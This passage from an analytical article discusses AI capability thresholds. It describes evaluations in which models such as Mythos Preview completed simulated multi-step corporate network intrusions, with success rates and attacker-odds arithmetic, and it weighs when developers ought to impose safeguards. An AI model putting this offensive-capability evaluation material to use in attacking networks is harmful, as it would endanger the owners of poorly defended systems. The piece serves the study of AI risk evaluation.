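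A developer can impose a major restriction on a model without any threshold requiring it. Anthropic's policy had no formal threshold for cybersecurity, and the company says the policy didn't require it to withhold Mythos Preview from the public. Anthropic withheld it because of what the model could do to real software.

### Completing a whole attack

In cybersecurity, testers can come closer to observing the dangerous capability directly. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on 35 problems from Cybench, a set of short hacking exercises, and the model solved every problem on every attempt, so the benchmark could no longer measure improvement. External testers instead gave the model simulated computer networks with common weaknesses, such as outdated software and reused passwords. To succeed, the model had to move from one machine to the next and reach a fixed goal, such as stealing particular data.

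A complete attack is much harder than its parts, because errors compound over a long task. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one of these simulations, an attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has run the same kind of test. Research & Development World reports that a newer version of Mythos completed one of the institute's simulations in six of ten attempts and a second in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the first simulation in three of ten attempts.

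These results don't establish that Mythos is better than GPT-5.5. If the two were equally good, and nine of the 20 attempts succeeded, Mythos would get at least six of the nine by chance about 18% of the time. But a safety threshold doesn't depend on which model is better, and a success rate too low to be useful to a programmer who checks every result could be enough for a criminal. If each attempt independently has a 30% chance of success, an attacker who tries ten times has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once.

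Real attackers may not get ten attempts, because a failed one can alert the target. The test that Mythos Preview passed had no active defenders, so it supports a claim only about small, poorly protected networks. It is still better evidence than a staff survey, because the testers wrote down the goal beforehand and anyone with the logs can check whether the model reached it.

### Too early or too late

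How sure a developer should be before it acts depends on the cost of each mistake. Let p be the chance that a model has crossed a threshold, C the cost of the safeguards and L the harm they would prevent if it has. Acting is worthwhile when

p > C / L.

If the harm would be 20 times the cost of the safeguards, the developer should apply them at any probability above 5%. A survey whose lowest answer is "under 50%" can't help with that decision, so METR's criticism of the scale matters more than its criticism of the sample.

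In cybersecurity, restricting a model too early hinders defenders, because the skills that help an attacker break into a system also help its owner find the holes first. Anthropic acknowledged that blocking suspicious requests to Opus 4.6 could hinder legitimate research and defensive work. It chose an extra-wide safety margin for Opus 5.5 while it tried to reduce false alarms. It gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders first, which reduced the harm to defensive work, though everyone else had to wait.

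Acting early seems less burdensome for automated research. According to METR, Anthropic said in its February report that if it became less confident that Opus 4.6 fell short of the threshold, it would need to make its risk reports more comprehensive. That takes staff time but doesn't take a useful tool away from anyone. However, crossing the threshold might eventually require more burdensome measures, and a developer that declares every doubtful model over the threshold will find it harder to draw attention to one that has actually crossed it.

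Acting too late on automated research could do more harm than in most other areas, because the feedback loop would begin inside the company. Anthropic's staff started using Mythos Preview widely on 24 February, after a 24-hour safety review and six weeks before the system card appeared. If the model had been able to double the pace of research, it would have been helping to build its successor throughout those six weeks. The assessment for automated research therefore has to come before employees start working with the model, whereas a decision at release can still protect the public from its hacking skills.
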